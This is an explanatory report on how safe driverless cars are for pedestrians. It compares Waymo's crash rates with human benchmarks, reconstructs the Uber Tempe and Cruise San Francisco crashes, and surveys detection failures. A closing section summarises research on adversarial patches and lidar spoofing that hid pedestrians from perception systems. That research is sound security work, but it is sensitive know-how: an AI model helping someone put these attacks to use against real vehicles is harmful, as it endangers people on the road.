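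| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin result is based on two crashes, too few to show whether the cars were worse there. The San Francisco figure is based on more data.

Only one of the paper's 64 crashes involved a pedestrian. That is 76% below the human rate, but the 95% interval runs from 97% fewer to 69% more, so the difference is not statistically significant. Human drivers would have had about four such crashes over the same distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have one or none about 8% of the time. The headline figure of 68% independently supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less. The pedestrian result is in the same direction as Waymo's figures but is too uncertain to confirm them.

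The number is so low partly because most reported contact between these cars and pedestrians is very slight. Teoh and colleagues found 39 collisions involving a pedestrian across all companies, counting cars with and without a human supervisor, and judged only six serious enough for a police report.

If the cars protected pedestrians by often braking needlessly, other drivers should rear-end them unusually often. Teoh and colleagues also counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another driver rear-ended one of the cars, a rate per mile 40% lower than for human drivers. The interval around that estimate just includes no difference, but there is no sign that the cars are rear-ended more often.

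### The trouble with San Francisco

Waymo claims its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes there. Part of the gap exists because the 35% covers crashes of every severity. For injury crashes alone, the reduction in the IIHS figures is about 76%. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the benchmarks.

Waymo's benchmark includes a correction for unreported crashes, which must be removed by multiplying by 0.68 before comparing it with IIHS's. The two groups worked separately, and both benchmarks are then 1.33 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix. They are also close in Los Angeles, at 1.69 for Waymo and 1.73 for IIHS. But in San Francisco, Waymo's is 4.56 and IIHS's is 1.27.

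Geography explains at least some of this. Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city of San Francisco in those years, on some of the densest streets in the country, and Waymo weights its benchmark towards those streets. IIHS used the whole urbanised area, which includes Oakland and other places across the bay where the cars did not go. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They also note that the official mileage for San Francisco changed abruptly in 2024, possibly because of a data error. The total they used rose by more than a quarter in a year, which lowers the human crash rate.

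Waymo's approach is better in principle because a regional average gives too little weight to the places where pedestrians are concentrated. But its result depends on how well the weighting works, and 30% of the miles come from the San Francisco Bay Area, so it is worth checking the pedestrian figure without any weighting.

The IIHS data contain 18,723 human-driven crashes involving a pedestrian in 222 billion miles, or 0.084 per million. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 23 such crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's seven is 69% fewer, and even the top of the interval, 14.4, is 37% fewer. This comparison is harsh on Waymo because it counts every injury that anyone alleged against its cars, but only those human crashes that reached the police, across whole metropolitan areas. The conclusion that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians per mile therefore holds without Waymo's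 benchmark, although the exact figure of 93% depends on it.

### Could the comparison still mislead?

The most obvious objection is that the data come from Waymo, which supplies the mileage and whose staff write the crash reports. The law requires these reports, NHTSA can investigate gaps, and Waymo publishes a list of the cases it counts so that others can repeat the calculation. A company can still fail to report properly. NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise in 2024 after Cruise had not fully reported a crash that injured a pedestrian. But if Waymo's true record were only average, it would have to be hiding 86 crashes with injured pedestrians, many of whom would have lawyers, or overstating its mileage by a factor of 13.

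Insurance claims are another check, because injured people make them regardless of what a company tells its regulator. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% below those for human drivers in general. The claims cover everyone, so they don't measure injuries to pedestrians separately.

A second complaint is that Waymo chooses where its cars drive. It can suspend the service in a storm and avoid junctions that its software handles badly. Weighting by map cell adjusts for differences between neighbourhoods, but not for the choice of streets within a cell or the time of day. Official mileage is an annual average, so Waymo cannot match its benchmark to the hours when its cars are out. This could make human drivers look safer by comparison, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study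 happened in the dark, against 27% of the human ones. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. It is easier to stop on slower streets, but more people walk there. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit, so the net effect is unknown.

These choices would affect how many pedestrians the cars encounter per mile rather than how reliably they brake. Only a very large difference in encounters could explain all of a thirteenfold gap, but a smaller one could explain part of it.

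The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and old cars without automatic emergency braking. CleanTechnica suggests that a comparison with new cars might look less impressive. The Swiss Re study made that comparison and found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. There appears to be no equivalent comparison for pedestrians. If careful, sober drivers had a third of the average rate, they would have had 31 crashes over Waymo's miles, still more than four times as many as its cars had. The one-third figure is only an illustration because, as Waymo points out, nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Teoh and colleagues add that having a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a car safe.

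About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to hurt, which makes the overall injury rate look better. This doesn't affect the rate of pedestrian injuries, because pedestrians are outside the car.

Near misses and failures to yield are missing from both sides of the comparison, which keeps it fair but leaves both unmeasured.

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Across all road users, it reports three crashes that caused serious injury or death, one in Phoenix and two in the San Francisco Bay Area, compared with about 58 expected. So at most three of the seven pedestrian crashes caused a serious injury or death, unless another did and Waymo could not obtain the police report.

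A rough calculation suggests that Waymo's 271.3 million miles are still far too few to compare its pedestrian death rate with that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues list 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, a rate that would put about six in fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If a quarter to two-fifths of those crashes killed a pedestrian, which is a plausible assumption for big cities, human drivers would have killed about two pedestrians over that distance. At the national rate of roughly 7,500 pedestrian deaths in 3.2 trillion miles, they would have killed fewer than one.

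Suppose human drivers would be expected to kill two pedestrians over those miles. A fleet exactly as deadly would still have about a one in seven chance of killing none. Waymo would need to drive a total of around 400 million miles without killing a pedestrian to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars kill fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. A single death would raise that to about 640 million. At the current pace of 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo could reach the lower figure in early 2027. The low injury count makes a low death rate likely but doesn't prove it, since a fleet could in theory avoid many minor collisions and still have an occasional fatal one.

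The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had a human supervisor behind the wheel, so it was not driverless. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of any kind in the federal reports for Level 4 cars from July 2021 to the end of 2024.

In 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car then hit her and dragged her, and the dragging probably made her injuries worse. She survived. Cruise stopped its driverless service that October.

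In August 2026 a man died in Dallas in a crash that involved a driverless car. Another car had hit him first. Any list of deaths involving driverless cars has to include him, but it would be wrong to describe him simply as a pedestrian killed by one. Judging the software requires knowing how much time and distance the driverless car had after the first impact, and whether the man would have survived that impact. The case is not in Waymo's published totals, which stop at June. All 271.3 million miles in those totals come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the Bay Area, so they exclude Dallas and the other newer cities.

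### Companies that don't publish their mileage

No other American company publishes enough mileage data to calculate a pedestrian injury rate. IIHS attributes 50 of the 159 police-reportable crashes to Cruise and ten to Zoox, some of them with a human supervisor in the car. Two of Cruise's driverless crashes involved a pedestrian, compared with one of Waymo's, but the companies' rates can't be compared without Cruise's mileage.

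*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined crash reports with the mileage that companies had to give California's regulators, covering about a million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise. Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in the same city. Most of those crashes were minor and few involved pedestrians, but the difference suggests that one company's record may not apply to another's cars.

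*Where ADS Crashes Differ* tries to work around the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types. If pedestrian crashes form a smaller share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, its cars must be better at avoiding them, relative to human drivers, than at avoiding crashes in general. The method works for every company that files federal reports, but it cannot detect a company whose cars have twice as many crashes of every type, because the mix would still match that of human drivers.

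Even if a company with a small fleet published its mileage, it couldn't quickly show that its cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Human drivers injure about one pedestrian every three million miles, according to Waymo's benchmark, so a company would need nearly nine million driverless miles without a single such injury to show that its cars do better. Tesla's first million unsupervised miles are far too few, because cars only as safe as the average human driver would have about a 70% chance of driving that far without injuring a pedestrian.

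The Chinese companies Baidu and Pony AI do not appear to publish counts of injured pedestrians, and China does not appear to have a public crash database like NHTSA's from which others could compile them. Baidu's 21 million autonomous miles in a single quarter would be plenty for estimating an injury rate if most of them were driverless. At that mileage, American human drivers would injure about seven pedestrians a quarter, and Waymo's cars would injure about one every six months. Chinese streets have different traffic and would need their own benchmark.

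## Why do self-driving cars sometimes fail to brake for a person?

A self-driving car can fail to brake for a person at any stage from sensing to braking. The sensors may not detect her. If they do, the software may mistake her for something else, or recognise a pedestrian but wrongly predict where she will go. It may detect that she is in the way and still not command the car to brake. Or it may send the right command and the car may not carry it out. Deliberate interference can cause some of the same failures, but the cases below were all accidents.

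| What goes wrong | Documented case |
|---|---|
| Not sensed | Tesla cars using driver assistance in glare, fog and dust, under federal investigation since 2024 |
| Sensed but misclassified | Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 |
| Tracked but wrongly predicted | Cruise driverless car, San Francisco, 2023 |
| Recognised but not acted on | Uber test car, Tempe, in the last 1.2 seconds |
| Commanded but not carried out | May Mobility car, Atlanta, 2026 (steering, not braking) |

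Most crashes involve more than one of these failures. The Tempe and San Francisco crashes are the most instructive because investigators published what the software registered at each moment.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed her at 39 mph. A human operator was in the driver's seat.

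The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reproduces the car's log. The SUV had a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the automated driving system reported no fault in any of them. Radar detected the pedestrian, Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. A car at that speed can stop on a dry road in about 53 metres, including a 1.2-second response time, which is roughly half the distance available.

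| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
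| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the software changed Herzberg's class, it discarded her earlier positions. Those positions would have shown something crossing the road at walking pace, which a car should brake for whether or not it can classify it.

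Correctly classifying her as a pedestrian might not have saved her, because the software assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's measured speed, but only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

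By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software had determined that Herzberg was in the car's path and that it could no longer steer around her. It then held off braking for one second, a delay that Uber called "action suppression" and had added because false alarms might make the car brake hard for no reason. Other vehicles had already rear-ended its test cars 25 times in 18 months, which may have added to that concern. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but nothing alerted her that she needed to. After that, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision entirely. It couldn't, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

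Removing the delay alone would have changed little, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum of 7 m/s². Based on the speeds in the log, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. If it had started braking then, with the same gradual build-up, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 18 mph, which most pedestrians survive.

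The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two sets of radars might interfere with each other, and the brake unit had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the result probably overstates how well the system would have worked. Still, switching it off removed protection that Uber had not fully replaced.

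### The human who was supposed to brake

Uber relied on its operator to brake in an emergency. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

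Uber had made inattention more likely by cutting the number of people in each test car from two to one in autumn 2017. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. It is hard to keep expecting an emergency after that many uneventful trips, an effect the NTSB calls automation complacency.

Multiplying the software's failure rate by an attentive supervisor's understates the risk, because supervisors sometimes look away. Suppose the software fails in one encounter in 10,000 and an attentive supervisor misses one failure in 100. The car would then hit someone once in a million encounters. If the supervisor looks away a third of the time, that becomes about once in 30,000, more than thirty times as often. These figures are invented, and the real risk may be worse, since better software gives supervisors less to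 do and they may look away more.

Safety drivers can also interfere with the automated driving system. In January 2026, the safety driver of a May Mobility car in Atlanta fell asleep with his hand on the steering wheel, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). His hand stopped the system from steering, and the car hit a fire hydrant. No published investigation appears to describe a driverless car that hit a pedestrian because its brakes failed when the system applied them. This could mean that duplicate brake systems work well, or that such a failure is too rare to have happened yet.

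### What Uber changed

Uber removed the one-second delay and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. It left Volvo's emergency braking on after changing the frequency of its own radars. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross at any point on the road. In Uber's simulation for the NTSB, the new version recognised Herzberg 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The company also went back to two people per car, added a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

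Driverless cars today are unlikely to have this exact fault, because it is well known and easy to avoid, and a company with nobody in the driver's seat cannot leave emergency braking to an operator. But the broader problem of losing track of a person the sensors have already detected contributed to another crash five years later.

### San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at almost 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her.

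Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash, and *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) assembles a timeline from its findings. While the woman was crossing the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. But Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk, so the car may still have broken the law.

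About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. The software did not account for the possibility that the two might collide, so the car kept gaining speed. The Nissan struck her within view of the Cruise car's cameras. Less than a second later, the software dropped its track of her, and from then on it recognised her only now and then.

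The pedestrian entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, about 6.6 metres ahead, when the car was doing 18.4 mph. Exponent found that immediate braking would have avoided hitting her. The car sent its braking command half a second after she entered the lane, triggered by a check for occupied space ahead that doesn't need to identify what is there. The car had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her.

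Cruise maintains that its car "unavoidably struck her", which is close to fair if we consider only the last 0.78 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needed 4.8 metres to stop, which left it about 0.2 seconds to respond, far less than the quickest car in Taylor's emergency-braking tests took. But the danger was visible much earlier. A driver who sees someone stranded in the next lane, with a car heading towards her, already has good reason to slow down. Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the software to handle such a case, but Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved.

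Exponent found no broken hardware or software malfunction. The system worked as designed in a situation its designers had not planned for, so tests for faulty parts would have found none.

Prediction software is hard to prepare for such scenes because recordings of them are scarce. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), Pu, Xie and colleagues had only 336 real close encounters to train a model of how cars and pedestrians evade each other. They then used the model to simulate 198,157 more. Simulation can supply many more examples, but these depend on what the model learned from the original few and on which situations the researchers thought to include. Other road users' movements can also be hard to predict. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Cruise admitted that its software could wrongly predict how articulated vehicles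 would move.

### After the impact

The woman's worst injuries may have come after the car had stopped. The software had to identify what the car had hit, then either keep the car still or pull it over out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. According to Exponent's findings, quoted in The Autopian, the lidar could detect only one raised leg just before the impact because the rest of her was too low and too close. The software classified the collision as a side impact, so it selected pulling over. A mapping error contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere to pull over to.

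The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The car stopped again because her legs made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a mechanical problem. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote-assistance staff had connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see that something was badly wrong, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just struck someone should not move again without a human's approval.

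Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision of this type, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At Waymo's current pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, a fault that rare would appear about 2 to 20 times a year, but a small test fleet could easily never encounter it.

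The recall dealt only with what the car did after a collision, but federal investigators had first asked whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. They reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Five ended in collisions, three of which caused injuries, and in all five the car had taken evasive action. The agency closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had gone out of business, without saying whether the cars had been cautious enough.

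Cruise also made it harder for others to learn from the crash. A law firm's investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Nobody pointed it out at those briefings. Staff played or tried to play a video, but connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly.

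### Could a car drag someone again?

Cruise's cars are off the road, but other companies still have to decide what a car should do when a person is beside or beneath it. Zoox recalled its software in May 2025, a year and a half after the Cruise crash. An e-scooter rider had run into one of its cars in San Francisco and fallen next to it, and the car had started moving again to finish its turn while the rider was still on the ground. It didn't touch the rider.

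A car can also hurt someone by staying still after a collision. In November 2025 a teenager got out of a moving Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency services lifted the car off. His foot was not broken. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a collision because of what happened to Cruise, though Waymo has not confirmed this.

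After a collision, staying put is a better default for a self-driving car than pulling over, because moving can turn a minor injury into a fatal one. That holds only if someone who can see under the car responds within seconds, so neither "always pull over" nor "never move" is a safe rule. Software that loses track of a person at close range could still make Cruise's mistake of pulling over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. A full repeat of that accident seems less likely now that every company knows about it, but no company appears to have published tests with a dummy lying under its car.

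### Darkness, glare and fog

The Tempe crash shows why the choice of sensors matters at night. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and lidar 5.2 seconds before it, but she became visible in the forward camera's recording only in the last two seconds, when the car was about 38 metres away. A car doing 45 mph needs about 39 metres to stop, even with a quick response, so a car relying on that camera alone would have had almost no margin, even with faultless software. The recording probably understates what a person could have seen, since NTSB investigators found the road considerably brighter when they visited at the same hour, and cameras have improved since 2018.

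Tesla dropped radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and now relies on cameras. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), copes when the cameras can't see well. It opened the case in October 2024, after a 2021 Model Y using FSD hit and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes (NHTSA, 2026), one of them fatal. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that six more incidents were under review.

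The suspected defect is in the part of FSD that should detect when glare, fog or dust has spoiled the camera image, and warn the driver. Investigators found crashes in which the warning came too late or not at all. In some, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. This failure is arguably worse than the poor image itself, because the software then treats an unreadable stretch of road as empty and keeps its speed, when it could have slowed down and alerted the driver.

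Tesla has since updated the warning system, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to the filing quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. On 2 July, NHTSA asked for more evidence in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "Radar saves us", according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). Investigators also want to know why Tesla changed a visibility warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its sound. The agency has not announced a finding.

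We can't calculate a failure rate from nine crashes among millions of cars, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles those cars drove in fog or glare, or how often the driver braked in time. Investigators also suspect that some crashes are missing from the data. The case is a reason to watch Tesla's robotaxis in the same conditions, but it is weak evidence about cars that also have lidar and radar.

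### Emergency braking at night

Tests of automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars give clearer numbers, because testers can repeat the same approach many times. Taylor ran his tests in daylight, and results in the dark can be far worse. In January 2025 IIHS published night-time tests of three 2023 models, driven at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda did worse when the dummy's clothes had reflective strips, which help human drivers see pedestrians.

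The Subaru passed in the same darkness with the same dummy, so the other models' failures came from their particular designs rather than from a basic limit on what a car can detect at night. But real crashes suggest that the problem is common. An earlier IIHS study found that cars with pedestrian emergency braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no fewer on unlit roads at night.

The main lesson of these tests for robotaxis is that good braking by day is poor evidence of good braking at night, and that a pedestrian's clothing can matter in unexpected ways. No driverless-car company appears to publish how often its cars detect pedestrians in the dark, so outsiders can judge them only by the crash record, which mixes day and night.

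### Are some people harder to detect?

A detector may do worse on people who look different from most of those in its training images. The largest measured difference is between children and adults. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images in which they had labelled people's age, sex and skin tone. The detectors' miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, presumably partly because children are smaller and cover fewer pixels.

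The evidence on skin tone is weaker, with 3,513 labels compared with 20,115 for age. The first version of the study, released in 2023, reported that detectors did about 7.5 points worse on people with darker skin. The revised version emphasizes age instead. A real difference is plausible, particularly in poor light, but these results don't show conclusively how large it is.

All eight were research detectors working on single camera images. A driverless car examines the same scene many times a second, and most robotaxis also use lidar, which measures shape and distance regardless of skin tone. A detector that misses half of all children in any one image would miss only about one in a thousand in all of ten consecutive images if its errors were independent, but they aren't, because a child who is half hidden or in deep shadow in one image usually still is in the next. A deployed car's error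 rate must therefore lie between one in two and one in a thousand, probably much nearer one in a thousand, but nobody has published it.

A detector trained mostly on upright people may have trouble recognizing someone who is lying down, crouching, or bending over, as a child might to pick up a ball. Lidar should still register something solid, unless the person is so close that the car's bodywork hides them, as happened in San Francisco. Cruise said in its recall that the defect could arise when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

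We can't yet tell from the crash record whether deployed cars do worse with children. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 involving a driverless Waymo in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The reviewers found only one, the Santa Monica crash, in which a moving Waymo hit another vehicle or a pedestrian and could plausibly share the blame. By Waymo's account the car detected that girl promptly, so the crash is no evidence that its software is worse at recognising children. For a fair comparison, we would need to know how many children and adults the cars encounter and how often they brake late for each. Waymo presumably has those figures in its driving logs but has not released them.

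## Can an attacker make the car fail to brake?

Researchers have hidden a pedestrian from a moving car's lidar, and have made a small self-driving test vehicle hit an obstacle it otherwise stopped for. Both were adversarial attacks, which deliberately change what a car senses to cause a wrong decision. No such attack is known to have made a driverless car hit a pedestrian.

An attacker can make the car miss a real object and fail to brake, or detect one that isn't there and brake unnecessarily. Making the car miss a real object is the direct threat to a person in the road, but in most tests this has been harder to do.

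### Altered signs and clothing

The neural networks that find objects in camera images, called detectors, can react strongly to printed patterns that mean nothing to a person. An attacker can design a pattern that makes a detector miss an object or mistake it for another. In many published tests, researchers attacked a detector on its own and reported high success rates.

Complete cars have proved harder to fool than sign detectors tested on their own. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published attacks in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and tried them on four cars from popular brands, all with driver assistance that reads traffic signs. They drove each car at 5 mph towards altered stop signs and speed-limit signs in a car park, without any access to its software. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 never worked, whereas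 the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors the attacker had not seen. The other two combinations, both stop-sign attacks on the same car, worked in all three runs, so the low overall success rate understates that model's vulnerability to altered stop signs.

This is partly because three of the four cars kept a sign in memory once they had detected it. When Wang and colleagues showed them a sign for as little as one second and then removed it for a minute, the cars still acted as if it were there until they had driven past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, whereas a fake sign only has to work once. When the researchers recalculated earlier results to account for this, the reported success rates of some attacks fell from 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less.

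A car cannot remember a pedestrian in the same way, because people move. Tracking software typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after last detecting it. But at 25 mph a car travels 33 metres in three seconds, more than twice the distance it needs to stop on a dry road if it responds quickly. One good detection at the right distance could therefore be enough for the car to stop in time.

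Few studies try to hide a person from a camera on a moving car. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a person with a printed pattern on their chest stood facing a car while a phone inside it filmed the approach at about 7 km/h (4 mph). A small detector missed the person throughout the last four metres, which took more than two seconds. The detector ran without tracking or a second sensor, and it did not control the brakes. The test shows that a pattern can keep hiding a person from a detector as the view changes, but it does not show that a car would have hit anyone.

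Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tested a complete driving program in a simulator with pedestrians wearing T-shirts whose flower design a detector tended to classify as a stop sign. One pedestrian never affected the car in ten runs, and neither did two standing still. Two pedestrians walking along with the car brought it to a full stop in up to half of the runs. They also criticise an earlier simulated attack that was meant to make a car speed up and hit the person wearing the pattern. They argue that it looked more effective than it was because the person stood motionless in the middle of the road, facing the car.

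Other parts of the software can also correct a fooled network's errors. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three camera-based driving programs in the same simulator. They assumed the attacker had full access to the neural network but not to the rest of the program. Some attacks made the network output a wrong turn, but the steering controller or a rule based on satellite positioning corrected it. Attacks that made the car stop transferred between programs much more easily.

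Makers can also harden the detector itself. *AdROD* (2026) describes an outdoor test in which a pattern on a stop sign fooled an ordinary detector about 76% of the time and fooled two hardened versions 31% and 35% of the time. That is a large improvement, but still a poor result for a detector working alone.

### Hiding a person from lidar

The strongest evidence that an attack could prevent braking concerns lidar. A laser aimed at a lidar unit can overwrite the returns from the unit's own, weaker pulses. Until recently, researchers had shown this only within 15 metres and at walking speed or slower.

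In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (presented in February 2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues drove a car carrying a lidar unit at up to 60 km/h (37 mph) along a private road, past a pedestrian standing two metres outside the lane. Their roadside equipment began the attack from about 110 metres away. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian during the attack, and how often it found the pedestrian without one.

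| Distance to the pedestrian | Hidden at 40 km/h | Hidden at 60 km/h | Detected without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 to 30 m | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 10 to 20 m | 76% | 85% | 100% |
| Under 10 m | 71% | 85% | 50% |

At 60 km/h, a car that takes half a second to respond needs about 28 metres to stop on a dry road. If lidar were its only sensor and a pedestrian stayed hidden until the car was 20 metres away, it would probably hit them. At 40 km/h it needs about 14.5 metres, and the detector still found the pedestrian about a quarter of the time at distances of 10 to 20 metres. A car that braked at the first of those detections might stop in time or hit the person at low speed, but one that waited for several in a row, to avoid false braking, probably wouldn't do either.

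The team also attacked a newer lidar unit that marks its own pulses to recognise them. Beyond 50 metres, the attack still hid the pedestrian every time. At 20 to 30 metres it succeeded about half the time, but the detector used with that unit found the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack. The test therefore can't show how well the marking works at the distance that matters most.

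No automated system controlled the brakes in those drives. To test braking, Sato and colleagues used a small driverless vehicle with one older lidar unit, running the open-source driving program Autoware. Without interference, it stopped seven metres short of an inflatable dummy car. Under attack, it drove into the dummy at up to 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, the attackers made the vehicle detect a wall that wasn't there, and it stopped and stayed still for as long as the attack continued.

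An attacker would need expensive, purpose-built equipment beside the road. The researchers assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar unit at a known height. They did not test a commercial robotaxi, and they acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own defences. Before publishing, they warned companies that use lidar in Level 3 and Level 4 cars.

Researchers have also suggested defences. Newer lidar units vary the timing of their pulses to avoid interfering with each other, and this already defeats some attacks. Software should also be able to recognise attacks that hide objects, because they leave a distinctive scatter of random points. If the software detects that the lidar is unreliable, the car can slow down even if it can't tell what is being hidden.

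### Do more sensors solve the problem?

A laser aimed at the lidar doesn't blind the cameras or the radar. How much this helps depends on what the software does when its sensors disagree. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from the lidar 96% of the time, and the camera software misses them 5% of the time as usual. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a person, and the misses are independent, it fails only when both miss:

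0.96 × 0.05 = 4.8%

If it brakes only when both sensors agree, it fails unless both succeed:

1 − (0.04 × 0.95) = 96.2%

A second sensor therefore protects the pedestrian only if the car brakes when just one sensor detects them. But this also means an attacker who fools a single sensor can stop the car. Real systems combine sensor data in more complex ways, but they face the same trade-off, and a maker who cares about pedestrians will lean towards stopping.

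Attackers can also target several sensors at once. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and found that only a few dealt with combined sensors. One of these used specially designed objects that interfered with camera, lidar and radar together and got past the checks between them. Khan and colleagues argue that the software reconciling the sensors also becomes a target. They combined false signals to a camera and a lidar unit to produce an obstacle that wasn't there, but only in simulation. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) also coordinates false signals to a camera and lidar.

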